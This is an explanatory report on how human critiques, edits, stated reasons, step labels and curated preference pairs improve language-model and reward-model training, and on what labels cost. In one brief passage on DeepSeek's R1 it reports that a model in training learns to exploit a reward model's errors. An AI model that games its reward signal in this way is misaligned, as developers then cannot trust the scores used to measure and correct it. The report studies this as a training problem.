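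| Trained editor and trained critic | 64.4 | 86.4 |
| Trained editor and trained critic, after reinforcement learning | 62.8 | 87.0 |

The critiques helped only on the difficult questions, where they added about two points to the trained editor's score. Each Arena Hard score has a margin of error of about 1.5 points, so this gain is uncertain. On simple questions, the editor did better without critiques.

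People also compared Nemotron's original answers with revised answers from a larger version of the system, which generated several answers and many critiques. They preferred the revised answer for 16 prompts and the original for 7, and rated the two about the same for 21. If the systems were equally good, there would be about a 5% chance of people preferring the revised answer for at least 16 of the 23 prompts where they had a preference.

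The closest comparison with plain choices used a reward model to pick the best of 16 answers, which raised the Arena Hard score to 88.5. The system of critiques and edits reached 91.0 with about the same amount of generated text. Because the system also used the reward model to pick its final answer, the experiment measures what critiques and edits add to that selection but doesn't test whether they can replace it.

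Wang and colleagues then fine-tuned other models on the system's finished answers. Llama 3.3 70B improved from 62.4 to 88.8 on Arena Hard. However, the answers came from Nemotron, a stronger model, and a reward model had selected them, so it's unclear how much of the gain came from the edits.

### Ranking an edit above the chosen response

Meta's annotators chose between two responses and rated the strength of their preference, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). They could then improve the chosen response by editing it or telling the model what to change. For some prompts, this produced three ranked responses, with the edited one first, the chosen one second and the rejected one last.

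Three ranked responses give three preference pairs instead of one, although the pairs overlap. The extra pairs can also correct errors in the response the annotator chose. For example, an annotator might choose a summary that wrongly says "Friday" because the other summary omits the meeting. Training on that choice alone would teach the model to write "Friday", but including the edited version teaches it to prefer "Thursday".

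Meta trained its reward model on all three responses and used DPO to train the policy. It added a small term to the DPO loss that raises the probability of the preferred response. This counters the problem described for image captions, where DPO makes the wrong word less likely without making the right one more likely. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* doesn't report how much the edits improved the model, so Meta's use of them shows that editing is workable at scale, but not that it works better than using the same time to collect more choices.

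### Revisions based on a critique

An annotator can also leave all the rewriting to the model. In *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale*, Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2023) paid annotators to choose between two summaries of each of 5,000 Reddit posts, describe the most important shortcoming of a third, and write an ideal summary of their own. The same person did all three tasks for a given post, so differences between annotators can't explain differences between the forms of feedback.

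The method is called imitation learning from language feedback and has three steps:

1. A 175-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 receives the post, the faulty summary and the critique, and writes five revisions.
2. The same model estimates which revision best incorporates the critique.
3. The developer fine-tunes GPT-3 to produce that revision from the post alone, so that it no longer needs the critique.

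Fine-tuning on these revisions worked at least as well as fine-tuning on the annotators' own summaries at every dataset size. Evaluators preferred the annotators' summaries to the ones from Reddit 72% of the time, so the annotators weren't poor writers. A more likely explanation is that the revisions were closer to what the model would have written anyway.

Combining critiques with choices gave better results than either form of feedback alone. The model trained on revisions wrote 64 summaries, and a reward model trained on choices picked one. Evaluators preferred that summary to the annotator's in 50.8% of cases.

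Selecting revisions was a weak point. The model's choice beat a random revision 56% of the time, but the longest revision did so 65% of the time. Choosing the revision most similar to the critique, as the team had done in its 2022 study, worked no better than chance. The researchers had written the critiques themselves in that study, and Scheurer and colleagues suspect that the method failed this time because the new annotators' critiques were more varied.

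The method also depends on a model that can follow a critique. When Scheurer and colleagues asked GPT-3 models to remove up to three specific words from a sentence, the 175-billion-parameter model produced exactly the right result 38.5% of the time, compared with 8.2% for a model with 6.7 billion parameters and 1.7% for one with 1 billion. Newer small models follow instructions much better, so these figures are a poor guide to the size a developer would need today.

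### Comments placed before the question

Luo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards*, train a model on written comments without producing any revised answers. The model answers a question, a critic comments on the answer, and training makes the model more likely to give that answer when the comment appears before the question. The model learns which kinds of answer receive which comments. When using the trained model, the developer puts a favourable comment before each new question.

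Luo and colleagues call the result a feedback-conditional policy. With enough data, its probability of giving response y to prompt x after comment c follows Bayes' rule:

$$\pi(y \mid x, c) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\; p(c \mid x, y)$$

Here π_ref is the original model and p(c | x, y) is the probability that the critic makes comment c about response y to prompt x. Suppose the original model answers a question correctly 20% of the time, and the critic writes "correct and clear" for 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones. Putting that comment before the question raises the share of right answers to 0.18/(0.18 + 0.08), or 69%.

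The table shows the average accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B on five mathematics tests. In the online stages, the model writes new answers and receives new feedback on them.

| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 27.0% |
| Fine-tuning on right answers only | 30.4% |
| Comments before the question | 28.8% |
| Online reinforcement learning on numerical scores | 38.4% |
| Comments before the question, then online training on new comments | 38.7% |

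The same critic produced both the scores and the comments, so this is a fairly direct comparison of numerical and written feedback, and the two did equally well. The method still needs an answer key, because the researchers built the first batch of training data from one right and one wrong answer to each question.

How a developer uses comments can matter more than what they contain. When Luo and colleagues trained the model to write the comments instead of answering in light of them, accuracy fell to 9.1%. They also had to remove comments about length from the online stage, because praise for conciseness led to shorter answers, which received the same praise, and training became unstable.

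### Casual and professional feedback

Luo and colleagues also used GPT-5-nano to simulate casual comments from users and careful comments from professional reviewers, and compared the two. For each answer, the model wrote a colloquial comment, such as "That looks right to me", and then a more precise one about correctness, clarity and reasoning.

Training on reviewer-style comments raised accuracy from 27.0% to 35.3%, and training on user-style comments raised it to 32.8%, a gain about 70% as large. But the 2.5-point difference between them is similar to the effect of changing the batch size, which raised accuracy by 2.4 points in one test and 3.4 in another.

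Real users also differ from reviewers in what they know. A user who can't follow a proof may praise a wrong one. In the experiment, GPT-5-nano assessed each answer once and worded that assessment in two styles. The results suggest that a model can learn from loosely worded comments when the underlying assessment is sound, but they provide no evidence that ordinary users' assessments are sound enough.

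### Short human reasons for a choice

Asking for a sentence or two with each choice adds much less work than asking for an edit. NVIDIA collected such reasons for a companion dataset, described in *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025). Three to five annotators compared each pair of responses and justified their choice in 10 to 50 words. Agreement between annotators, measured by weighted kappa, was 0.89, about the same as for the team's previous preference dataset (0.88). It was high partly because the team had already removed outlying labels and pairs with large disagreements, and because weighted kappa penalises small disagreements only lightly.

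In *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation*, Hong, Yu and colleagues (2026) used these reasons to train judges, which are models that compare two responses, write an analysis and name the better one. They first had to clean the data because about 35% of the English pairs with a clear preference were exact duplicates, and most of the validation pairs also appeared in the training set. The dataset therefore has fewer separate judgments than its total of 40,476 entries.

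The usual way to train a judge is to reward it when its verdict matches the human choice. Hong and colleagues instead run the same model twice over each analysis, once with the annotator's reason in the prompt and once without. At each word, training moves the probabilities the model gives without the reason towards those it gives with it. In one example, an annotator wrote that a response was "difficult to read". With this reason in the prompt, the model was almost certain to name readability as a criterion. Without it, the model split its probability between several criteria.

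In a second version, training skips the 70% of words in each analysis where seeing the reason most increases the model's certainty. Hong and colleagues think training on these words teaches the judge to repeat one criterion, while training on the rest teaches it to consider several relevant ones. The table gives the accuracy of a 30-billion-parameter judge on two benchmarks.

| Test | Choices only | Reasons | Reasons, skipping 70% of words |
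|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench: chat | 74.1% | 76.7% | 80.5% |
| RewardBench 2: factuality | 71.8% | 78.5% | 79.2% |
| RewardBench 2: focus | 80.0% | 86.3% | 85.7% |
| RewardBench 2: mathematics | 87.4% | 81.4% | 84.2% |
| RewardBench 2: safety | 92.4% | 87.3% | 88.4% |
| Average of the two benchmarks | 80.3% | 80.2% | 82.5% |

Reasons helped most when the verdict depended on which criterion the judge applied. In mathematics the criterion is obvious, and a judge gains more from practice at applying it. The smaller judge, with 4 billion parameters, averaged 76.1% accuracy over both benchmarks when trained on choices alone, 77.7% with reasons, and 79.0% when training skipped most of the words. Reasons improved the larger judge's average only with skipping. Hong and colleagues tried four settings on these same benchmarks, and skipping 70% of the words scored best, so its advantage may be somewhat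 overstated.

The short human reasons also worked better than longer model-written rubrics. Hong and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 write a rubric for every pair, nearly eight times as long as the reason. With skipping, the smaller judge reached 79.0% using reasons and 77.7% using rubrics, probably because the annotator named the point that decided the choice, while the rubric added less relevant ones.

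People don't always know why they made a choice. In Wu's experiment, participants defended responses they had rejected. Hong's results suggest that stated reasons can still be useful, since a judge can learn which criteria matter for a type of question even if an annotator misremembers why they made a particular choice.

Hong and colleagues used their judges to pick the best of eight pieces of creative writing, and another model compared the picks with reference texts. The picks won 63.2% of the time when the judge had learned from reasons with skipping, and 55.6% when it had learned from choices alone. The researchers did not train a policy with the judges.

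### Labels for sentences and steps

Critiques usually describe an error in words, but annotators can also mark where it is. For their fine-grained method, Wu and colleagues had workers highlight errors in long answers and used these locations during reinforcement learning. Ordinary RLHF gives the policy one reward at the end of a response, so one false sentence in a ten-sentence answer also lowers the reward for the nine true ones. Wu and colleagues' factuality model instead gives a reward after each sentence, positive if it detects no error and negative if it detects one. A second model rewards relevance in shorter segments, and a third scores the whole answer for completeness.

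The resulting policy made fewer factual errors than one that Wu and colleagues trained on preferences. Marking errors took workers about as long as stating preferences. Developers can also change the weight of each reward without collecting new labels. Giving relevance less weight, for example, produced longer and more complete answers.

Mathematics suits this approach because a solution consists of steps, and one wrong step can invalidate everything after it. In 2023, Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI released PRM800K, a set of 800,000 human labels on the steps of 75,000 model-written solutions. Annotators marked each step as correct, incorrect or neutral, and stopped at the first error. A reward model trained on these labels estimates the probability that each step is correct, and a solution's score is the product of these probabilities. Ten steps at 98% each give a score of 0.82, but if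 one of them drops to 10%, the score falls to 0.08.

Lightman and colleagues used this reward model to choose among 1,860 solutions to each of 500 problems. It picked a correct solution for 78.2% of the problems, compared with 72.4% for a reward model trained only on whether final answers were right. Because the two models were trained on different solutions, the team also ran a smaller experiment that used the same solutions for both methods, with the large reward model supplying the labels instead of people. Training on step labels again gave better results.

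Step labels are more clearly useful for getting the reasoning right than for getting the answer right. In 2022, Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind found that, on easier word problems, checking only the final answer led to about as many correct answers as labelling the steps, but sound reasoning required step labels or a reward model that imitated them. This matters when people will read or reuse the reasoning, because a right answer can rest on flawed steps, as the experts who worked on *Multimodal RewardBench* often found.

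Later developers mostly moved to checking final answers during reinforcement learning. DeepSeek's January 2025 report on its R1 model lists step-level reward models among its unsuccessful attempts. DeepSeek wrote that steps are hard to define outside mathematics, that human labeling doesn't scale, and that the model being trained learns to exploit the reward model's errors. A program that compares the final answer with an answer key costs almost nothing and is much harder to exploit.

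Step labels remain useful for filtering and for finding errors. Meta trained both step-level and final-answer reward models for Llama 3 and used them to remove solutions with faulty steps from the training data. In 2025, Alibaba's Qwen team compared PRM800K's human labels with automatic ones. Automatic labels estimate whether a step is right from how often solutions that continue from it reach the right answer. Reward models trained on the human labels located errors more accurately, even though there were fewer human labels.

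### When a correction is worth more than a choice

A correction is most useful when there is only one right answer and the model doesn't already favour it. Changing "Friday" to "Thursday" identifies the right day and rules out the others, which a choice between "Friday" and "Monday" could not do.

If many answers are equally good, a correction mostly conveys the editor's taste. Suppose a letter of condolence could open in 20 equally good ways, a model uses each 5% of the time, and an editor replaces one with another. The fine-tuning loss on the new opening is log 20, or 3.0, so training will push the model towards it even though the original was just as good. In the meeting example, a model that always writes "Thursday" has a loss of zero. NVIDIA's editors introduced this problem when they changed responses to suit their own tastes, and the critiques helped because they gave the editors a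 reason for each change.

Ambiguous prompts make responses harder to correct, because even a careful editor can't tell which answer the user wanted. In *Instruction Quality Matters*, Lee, Lee and Chang (2026) compared two remedies using AI feedback. Revising the responses before DPO gave no clear improvement over the original pairs, with win rates of 38.1% and 39.7% on one test. Rewriting weak prompts and generating new responses raised the win rate to 47.8%.

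Corrections can also do harm if the annotator writes worse than the model. Meta's ranking places every edited response above the original. If 20% of edits make the response worse, 20% of those pairs have the wrong label, and the developer needs 2.8 times as many pairs for the same precision. More pairs won't help if the bad edits share a flaw, such as clumsy phrasing or missing detail, because the model will learn to imitate it.

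People who write poorly may still be good critics. For example, an annotator who can't write an elegant summary can still notice that a summary gives the wrong day for a meeting. In that case it is better to collect the annotator's comment and let the model write the revision, as Scheurer and colleagues did and as Meta allowed its annotators to do.

Finally, the model may be unable to reproduce the correction. NVIDIA's editing model often copied the original, and Scheurer's smaller models couldn't carry out simple changes. A related objection to RLHF-V is that its edits are off-policy, meaning that the model would rarely write them. Fine-tuning can make such edits more likely, but if the model lacks the knowledge behind them, it may learn to guess. Having annotators choose between two of the model's own responses avoids this risk because the model can already produce the better one.

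### As models write better than annotators

Choosing the better of two responses becomes harder as models improve. *Llama 2* (2023) describes 14 weekly batches of human preference data, with more than a million comparisons in total. As newer versions of the model wrote the responses, the share of pairs that annotators found nearly equal rose sharply. Critiques and edits could help with such pairs, because an annotator can point out a flaw that both responses have.

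But stronger models' responses also contain less to correct. On Arena Hard, NVIDIA's system of critiques and edits raised the score of Llama 3.3 70B by 12.4 points and that of the stronger Nemotron model by only 2.0. Two models are too few to establish a trend, and Nemotron had less room to improve. The annotators also worked on responses from models that were popular in August 2024, so the results are weak evidence of how many useful edits they could make to the output of a 2026 model.

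Edits will probably lose their value before critiques do, because an editor must write at least as well as the model, while a critic only has to notice something the model missed. But human critiques are also losing their advantage on general questions. Hong's study did not train Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, on NVIDIA's reasons, yet it averaged 84.5% on the two judging benchmarks, two points more than the best judge that was trained on them. Human feedback probably shaped Claude too, so the comparison doesn't show that judges don't need it. Models can also write critiques, including ones that help people find errors.

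A useful correction has to contain information that the model doesn't already have, but that information doesn't have to come from a person. Meta found that training its largest Llama 3 model on its own programming answers didn't help and could make it worse. The developers then ran the programs, returned the error messages to the model and asked it to try again. About 20% of the solutions were wrong at first but passed after the model revised them, so the developers could use them for training. No program can give equivalent feedback on the tone of a condolence letter or on what a user meant by an ambiguous request, so human comments are likely to stay useful longest for questions like these.

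## More data against better data

The cheapest way to enlarge a preference dataset is to reuse pairs that others have published. More than 40 public collections on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models and data, hold tens of millions of pairs, but models produced most of the responses and most of the labels. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) is a large test of how useful such pairs are before and after curation. Researchers at the company Skywork AI gathered 40 million pairs, selected 26 million and trained eight reward models on them.

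### How Skywork selected its pairs

In the human-guided stage, a language model first described each pair. It noted the type of task, whether the question had an objective answer, how controversial it was, what a good response needed, and how to judge this particular pair. An annotator then corrected the description and decided which response was better. Annotators had to use a search engine to check facts and a model to run code, but they made the final decision themselves. The developers then repeated three steps over eight rounds:

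1. They trained a reward model on pairs that language models had labelled, and tested it on the pairs that people had verified.
2. For each verified pair, they retrieved similar unchecked pairs, with more of them where the reward model had done badly.
3. Several language models labelled the new pairs, using up to eight similar human-verified pairs as examples.

Each verified pair that the reward model got wrong brought in eight new pairs. If the reward model got the pair right with confidence p, the pair brought in 8 × (1 − p) new pairs, rounded up, which meant four at 60% confidence and one at 90%. This concentrated the labelling where the reward model was wrong or less confident.

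The automatic stage covered the remaining tens of millions of pairs and used no human labour. The developers trained a second reward model on human-verified pairs alone. They kept a published pair if its label matched the output of this model and also that of either the best reward model from the human-guided stage or the language models. To save money, they ran the language models only on pairs whose labels did not match the output of that best reward model.

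People verified fewer than 500,000 pairs, about 2% of the final total, at an estimated $0.10 to $0.70 each. In a later check by the developers, people agreed with 86% of the labels in a sample of the pairs that the two reward models had kept, compared with 71% when two older reward models did the filtering.

### What the curation added

The developers tested the method on an earlier pool of 16 million pairs. The table shows the reward model's average score on benchmarks that mostly measure how often it ranks the better response higher.

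| Training data | Starting set | After 1 round | After 8 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| No curation | 70.0 | 70.5 | 72.2 |
| Curation by models alone | 71.0 | 71.5 | 74.2 |
| Human-guided curation | 71.0 | 74.0 | 79.0 |
| Human-guided curation, with rejected labels reversed | 73.0 | 77.0 | 83.0 |

The developers then added another 12 million uncurated pairs, and the reward model scored no higher than the one trained on the starting set. Combining nearly all the popular public datasets didn't help either. A reward model trained on the combination averaged 68.9, while one trained on the best single dataset averaged 69.4.

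The developers repeated the first round with parts of the method removed to see how much each contributed. Human curation added 2.3 points to the starting score, while plain curation by language models added 0.1. Showing the language models similar human-verified pairs improved their curation by 0.9 points. The 0.1 figure somewhat understates what models can do alone, because after eight rounds their curation scored two points higher than no curation. But similar models had produced many of the published labels, so a language model that checks them may repeat the original mistakes.

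The human contribution depended heavily on working conditions. In a separate test, the same annotators labelled three comparable groups of pairs, and the developers measured the gain over a starting score of 71.0.

| What annotators had | Gain |
|---|---|
| The conversation and two responses | 0.4 |
| Also a description of the pair and guidance on judging it | 1.1 |
| Also search engines, language models and the full checking procedure | 3.2 |

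Before the test, reward models trained on the three groups had differed by up to 0.6 points, so the gain of 0.4 could be due to chance, but the gain of 3.2 is too large for that. A developer who pays for quick, unaided choices shouldn't expect the benefit that Skywork reports for human curation, since Skywork's annotators worked with the same kinds of tools that a model could use.

These two tests cover only the first round, because repeating the whole process would have taken months. Later rounds build on earlier ones, so each part's contribution could grow or shrink.

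### How far curated data kept helping

In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, an 8-billion-parameter model trained on about 290,000 curated pairs, 1.8% of the 16 million, beat the best earlier open reward model, which had 70 billion parameters. This is good evidence for curation, but it doesn't show that a small dataset beat a large one, because the earlier model had learned from a version of Skywork's previous dataset, which has only about 80,000 pairs. The 290,000 pairs also came from the whole curation process, so their number doesn't measure how much human checking the result required.

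Scores also kept rising with volume once the data was clean. The largest gains came in the automatic stage, which added the most pairs. On the six benchmarks the developers used for this comparison, the earlier 70-billion-parameter model averages 73.3, while the finished 8-billion-parameter model averages 86.1. The 90-fold increase from 290,000 pairs to 26 million therefore raised the average by up to 13 points, or roughly two points per doubling. This estimate is rough because the two figures come from different versions of the dataset.

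The developers then recovered some of the 14 million discarded pairs by reversing their labels. This works because each label picks one of two responses, so reversing a wrong label makes it right. Adding the reversed pairs raised the average score on seven benchmarks from 85.8 to 88.6. In a sample, people agreed with 92% of the reversed labels, a higher rate than for the labels the developers had left unchanged. But the developers did not examine the reversed pairs thoroughly, and they warn that some may be noisy or reflect unusual preferences.

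### Reward accuracy and policy quality

All these scores are for reward models, but a developer ultimately wants a better policy. Skywork's researchers used four of their reward models to train two policies by reinforcement learning. The policy scores below are averages over four tests of conversation and instruction following.

| Reward model | Reward benchmarks | Llama-3.1-8B policy | Qwen2.5-7B policy |
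|---|---|---|---|
| None (fine-tuning only) | – | 33.2 | 40.0 |
| Older, 8 billion parameters | 69.1 | 31.6 | 45.9 |
| Older, 27 billion parameters | 71.2 | 34.4 | 49.0 |
| New, 4 billion parameters | 77.8 | 38.2 | 50.2 |
| New, 8 billion parameters | 85.8 | 40.9 | 52.3 |

Reward models with higher benchmark scores produced better policies in both columns, but the size of the improvement is hard to predict. The better of the two older reward models scored 2.1 points higher on the benchmark, and each policy trained with it scored about three points higher. The next 6.6 benchmark points came with a gain of 3.8 points for Llama but only 1.2 for Qwen. The weakest reward model improved Qwen by 5.9 points but left Llama worse than it was after fine-tuning alone. The four reward models also differ in size and starting model, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of curation on the policy.

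The link is loose partly because accuracy counts every wrongly ordered pair equally, while training pushes the policy towards the responses with the highest scores. Suppose a reward model ranks 20 responses perfectly, except that it puts the worst one first. It orders 171 of the 190 pairs correctly, which is 90% accuracy, but a developer who uses it to pick the best response will always get the worst. A reward model that reverses the order of the bottom ten responses and ranks the rest correctly is only 76% accurate, but it always picks the best response.

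In 2025, Razin and colleagues proved that even a perfectly accurate reward model can train a policy very slowly if it gives nearly equal scores to the responses the policy tends to write. The same reward model may give clearly different scores to another policy's responses, so no single accuracy figure can predict how well it will train every policy.

Scores on some benchmarks are also a poor guide to scores on others. As open reward models went from about 80 to over 90 on RewardBench, their scores on newer tests sometimes rose, sometimes fell and sometimes stayed the same. A dataset can suit one test in particular. Skywork trained a reward model on 100,000 choices by users of Chatbot Arena. The model scored 69.4 on a test made from other choices by the site's users, the highest score from any single dataset, but averaged only 61.7 across all seven tests.

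### The quality of the preferred response

With DPO there is no separate reward model, so researchers can measure directly how the data affects the policy. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, asked whether the chosen or the rejected response matters more. They assume that the two come independently from separate distributions, π_w for chosen responses and π_l for rejected ones, and show that the policy with the lowest DPO loss is

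$$\pi_{\mathrm{DPO}}(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \left(\frac{\pi_w(y \mid x)}{\pi_l(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta} \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

If a response is twice as common among the chosen responses as among the rejected ones, its weight at the optimum doubles when β is 1 and rises by a factor of 2¹⁰, or 1,024, when β is 0.1. Real training normally stops well short of this optimum.

The formula gives chosen and rejected responses equal importance, but Pan and colleagues argue for an asymmetry. A response that almost never appears among the chosen ones has a ratio near zero whether it makes up 5% or 20% of the rejected ones, so replacing bad rejected responses with terrible ones changes little. The rejected responses matter much more if they closely resemble the chosen ones, because then the ratio is near 1 and the model has almost nothing to learn.

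To test this, Pan and colleagues took five responses to each of about 42,000 prompts and used a reward model to rank them from best to worst. They then trained an 8-billion-parameter model with DPO on different combinations of these responses. The table shows the model's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval, which was 12.7% before DPO.

| Response that varied | Worst | Low | Medium | High | Best |
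|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen (the worst response was always rejected) | – | 25.8 | 26.7 | 30.9 | 36.5 |
| Rejected (the best response was always chosen) | 36.5 | 34.5 | 34.2 | 33.6 | – |

Improving the chosen response raised the win rate by 10.7 points, while changing the rejected one shifted it by at most 2.9 points. Every label in these datasets was correct by the reward model's standard, so label accuracy can't explain the difference. A model can learn little from perfectly labeled pairs if the better response in each is mediocre. The effect was much smaller on a mathematics test, where scores stayed between 78.6% and 80.8%.

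Pan and colleagues raised the win rate by 7.1 to 8.7 points by improving the chosen responses while keeping the gap in quality between chosen and rejected responses about the same. Widening the gap while keeping the chosen responses the same raised it by only 0.8 to 1.4 points, although a wider gap is often thought to make a pair more useful. Most of the benefit came from imitation, since fine-tuning on the best responses alone took the win rate from 12.7% to 35.8%, compared with 37.6% for DPO with the model's own answers as the rejected responses.

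A reward model ranked the responses and another model judged the results, so any preferences the two models share could exaggerate the effect. Still, the finding suggests that if annotators are choosing between poor responses, a developer should pay for better ones, such as corrected responses, before paying for more comparisons.

The most useful source of responses also depends on how much training the model has had. *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared public responses from many models with responses generated by the model being trained. The table gives length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval.

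| Model | Before training | After public responses | After its own responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B, no earlier preference training | 8.1 | 20.8 | 13.7 |
| Zephyr-7B, already trained on public responses | 20.8 | 23.8 | 33.3 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 24.6 | 27.7 | 34.0 |

They conclude that a model early in preference training gains most from variety, and a more advanced one from high-quality responses close to its own. Neither kind of data helped the small model Phi-2 much, but the overall pattern gives developers a reason to start with a broad dataset and spend more per preference pair later.

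### Easy pairs and difficult pairs

Developers can also keep only the pairs they expect to be most useful for training. *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (Qi, Xu and Jin, 2025) uses a model already trained with DPO to estimate each pair's difficulty. A pair counts as difficult if the chosen response's implicit DPO reward, β log(π/π_ref), is only slightly higher than the rejected response's, or is lower.

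Difficult pairs change the model more because DPO gives them more weight. A pair's weight is 0.5 when the chosen and rejected responses have equal implicit rewards, and 0.05 when the chosen response leads by 3. The weight rises to 0.95 when the chosen response trails by 3, but such a pair may have the wrong label. Qi and colleagues put these pairs first, whereas Skywork's filter treats a reward model's disagreement with a label as a reason to check, discard or reverse it.

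The table compares the most difficult 10% of each dataset with a random 10% and with the full set. Reward models had 2 billion parameters, and their scores are accuracies on RewardBench. DPO scores are length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval for an 8-billion-parameter policy.

| Dataset | Reward model: full set | Random 10% | Most difficult 10% | DPO: full set | Random 10% | Most difficult 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
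| SHP (385,000 pairs) | 70.1 | 68.8 | 70.6 | 17.8 | 16.6 | 17.9 |
| Skywork (77,000) | 78.1 | 71.9 | 75.9 | 18.1 | 19.6 | 20.6 |
| UltraFeedback (61,000) | 73.9 | 70.2 | 73.3 | 18.4 | 17.5 | 18.4 |
| RLHFlow (100,000) | 75.6 | 73.9 | 75.2 | 18.7 | 18.6 | 19.9 |

Difficult pairs were better than random ones every time. But for DPO, even a random tenth came within 0.2 points of the full set on average, so much of the saving came from redundancy in the data rather than careful selection. For reward models, the full set did better on three of the four datasets. It also did better on reasoning questions in all four, scoring 83.5% against 61.4% on Skywork's earlier dataset. Cutting this data by 90% reduced performance only slightly on conversation, but could reduce it a lot on questions with right or wrong answers.

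Selecting too few pairs also lowered accuracy. On SHP, a reward model trained on the most difficult 5% of pairs reached 62.8% accuracy, compared with 70.6% for 10% and 71.1% for 15%. With larger shares, accuracy fell slightly and stayed near 70%.

Chengqian Gao and colleagues gave the opposite advice in 2025. Their method, SDPO, favours pairs with a large margin because, in their view, very difficult pairs make training unstable. SDPO scored lower than difficulty-based selection on all four datasets in Qi's tests, but Qi and colleagues ran this comparison to support their own method. Both views can be right, depending on the dataset. Close pairs teach the model distinctions it hasn't learned if their labels are accurate, but dropping those pairs helps if most of the labels are wrong.

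Selecting pairs after labelling saves computing time but no human effort. In one test, it cut the total time for selection and training from 126 minutes to 83. A developer could reduce the number of labels needed by measuring the gap within each pair first and sending only close pairs to annotators. But annotators are less consistent on close pairs, so each label would need more care.

### Small sets of demonstrations

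In 2023, experiments with demonstrations popularized the idea that a small, carefully made dataset is enough. For LIMA, Meta's researchers and their collaborators fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter language model on 1,000 prompts and answers. They took 750 from sources such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow and wrote the other 250 themselves. Human evaluators judged LIMA's answers as good as GPT-4's or better for 43% of prompts. Increasing the number of Stack Exchange examples from 2,000 to 32,000 did not improve a smaller model's answers. The researchers argued that a model learns nearly all its knowledge in pretraining and that fine-tuning mainly teaches it how to present that knowledge.

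Meta used the same approach for its image generator Emu. It trained the model on 1.1 billion captioned images, then fine-tuned it on about 2,000 exceptionally attractive pictures chosen by people. Evaluators found the fine-tuned version's images more appealing than the original's 82.9% of the time.

Later work limited the claim to certain skills. In 2023, Dong and colleagues found that general conversational ability levelled off after about 1,000 examples, while mathematics and programming kept improving with more. In 2024, Raghavendra and colleagues reported steady gains from larger fine-tuning sets in mathematics, programming and multi-step reasoning. They found that a handful of examples changed the style of the answers, but accuracy needed more examples to peak. LIMA's evaluation relied on general judgments of answers, which can miss such differences.

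Small training sets can still work in mathematics if the model already has most of the skill. In 2025, Muennighoff and colleagues selected 1,000 problems with worked reasoning from a pool of 59,000. Training on the whole pool improved the results little further. A stronger model had written the reasoning, so the study tested data selection, not human demonstrations.

Image preference datasets, by contrast, have grown larger. HPSv3, a 2025 model that scores generated images, learned from a dataset of about 1.17 million human comparisons, which includes real photographs and images from many generators, old and new. Emu's developers could use 2,000 examples because they wanted to move one generator towards one attractive style. A scoring model needs a wider range of examples because it has to compare good and bad images of almost any subject, including images from generators that may not be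 in its training data.

### When volume wins

A random sample of 1,000 pairs contains few examples of any rare type of prompt. In Skywork's collection, 0.16% of prompts ask for brainstorming, which is one or two in a sample of 1,000, about 460 in 290,000 and more than 40,000 in 26 million. If a type of medical question appears once in 100,000 prompts, even 290,000 pairs will contain about three examples. A developer who knows that such questions are missing can collect them directly for much less money, so volume is most useful for rare cases that nobody thought to request.

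Extra pairs provide this coverage only if they add something new. In Tülu 3, adding new prompts improved DPO results, but adding more response pairs for existing prompts did not. Counting pairs can therefore exaggerate how much a dataset has grown.

Additional data also seems to help more when questions have objective answers. In 2025, Alibaba's Qwen team and its collaborators trained the WorldPM reward models, with up to 72 billion parameters, on 15 million preference pairs from public forums. Performance on objective questions improved with scale, at least for the larger models, but performance on subjective preferences showed no consistent trend. When people disagree about tone or level of detail, even millions of labels may not give the model a consistent answer to learn.

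Skywork's results suggest that this limit isn't absolute. Its earlier 8-billion-parameter reward model scored 62.2 on the test of Chatbot Arena users' choices, and the new one scored 77.3. Skywork had increased both the curation and the volume of its data, so either could explain the gain. The public data Skywork used also includes choices from Chatbot Arena, so the new model may have learned what that site's users like instead of what people prefer in general.

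Accurate labels can make additional data more valuable. *Learning Distributions from Samples and Qualities* (Jourdan and Flammarion, 2026) studies a simplified version of this problem. Suppose annotators accept a picture only if its brightness is above some threshold, and a developer wants to find that threshold. If every label is exact, the threshold must lie between the brightest rejected picture and the darkest accepted one. With ten times as many pictures, that interval is about a tenth as wide. If annotators become unsure near the threshold, their labels there are nearly random, and ten times as many pictures reduce the error only by a factor of about 3.2 (√10).

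Jourdan and Flammarion prove the faster rate for several simple probability distributions, and only for methods that treat every label as a strict constraint. Language models don't meet those conditions. The closest practical case is a task where a program can check each answer exactly, such as a calculation with a known result.

For most preferences, some labels will be wrong, but more data can compensate if the errors are random. If 14% of Skywork's 26 million labels are wrong, as the human check suggests, they are worth about 13.5 million perfect labels under the noise formula. That is still far more than the number of pairs people verified, which was under 500,000. But the filter keeps a wrong label when its reward models make the same mistake, so the remaining errors may cluster in particular kinds of question. For those questions, more filtered pairs would reinforce the mistake, and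 the developer would need new human-verified labels to correct it.

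## What human feedback costs

An annotator's pay is only part of the cost of a label. Developers also pay to recruit and train annotators, to have someone review the work, and often to have a platform organise all of this. Some labels then fail the checks, so developers have to spread the whole cost over the ones that pass. The cost of one usable label is

$$C = \frac{\frac{t}{60}\,w + T + V}{(1-m)\,s}$$

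Here t is the number of minutes per label, w is the hourly pay, T is the recruiting and training cost per label, and V is the review cost per label. The share of the price that the platform keeps is m, and the share of labels that pass the checks is s. If a platform recruits the annotators, its share of the price normally covers recruiting, so T includes only paid training.

Suppose a crowd worker earns $15 an hour and takes one minute to choose between two short answers. The worker gets one hour of paid training for every 500 labels, and a reviewer redoes one label in five. Now suppose a physicist earns $170 an hour and takes 40 minutes to correct a long solution. The physicist gets two hours of training for every 40 corrections, and a second physicist spends 15 minutes checking each correction. In both cases the platform keeps a third of what the customer pays.

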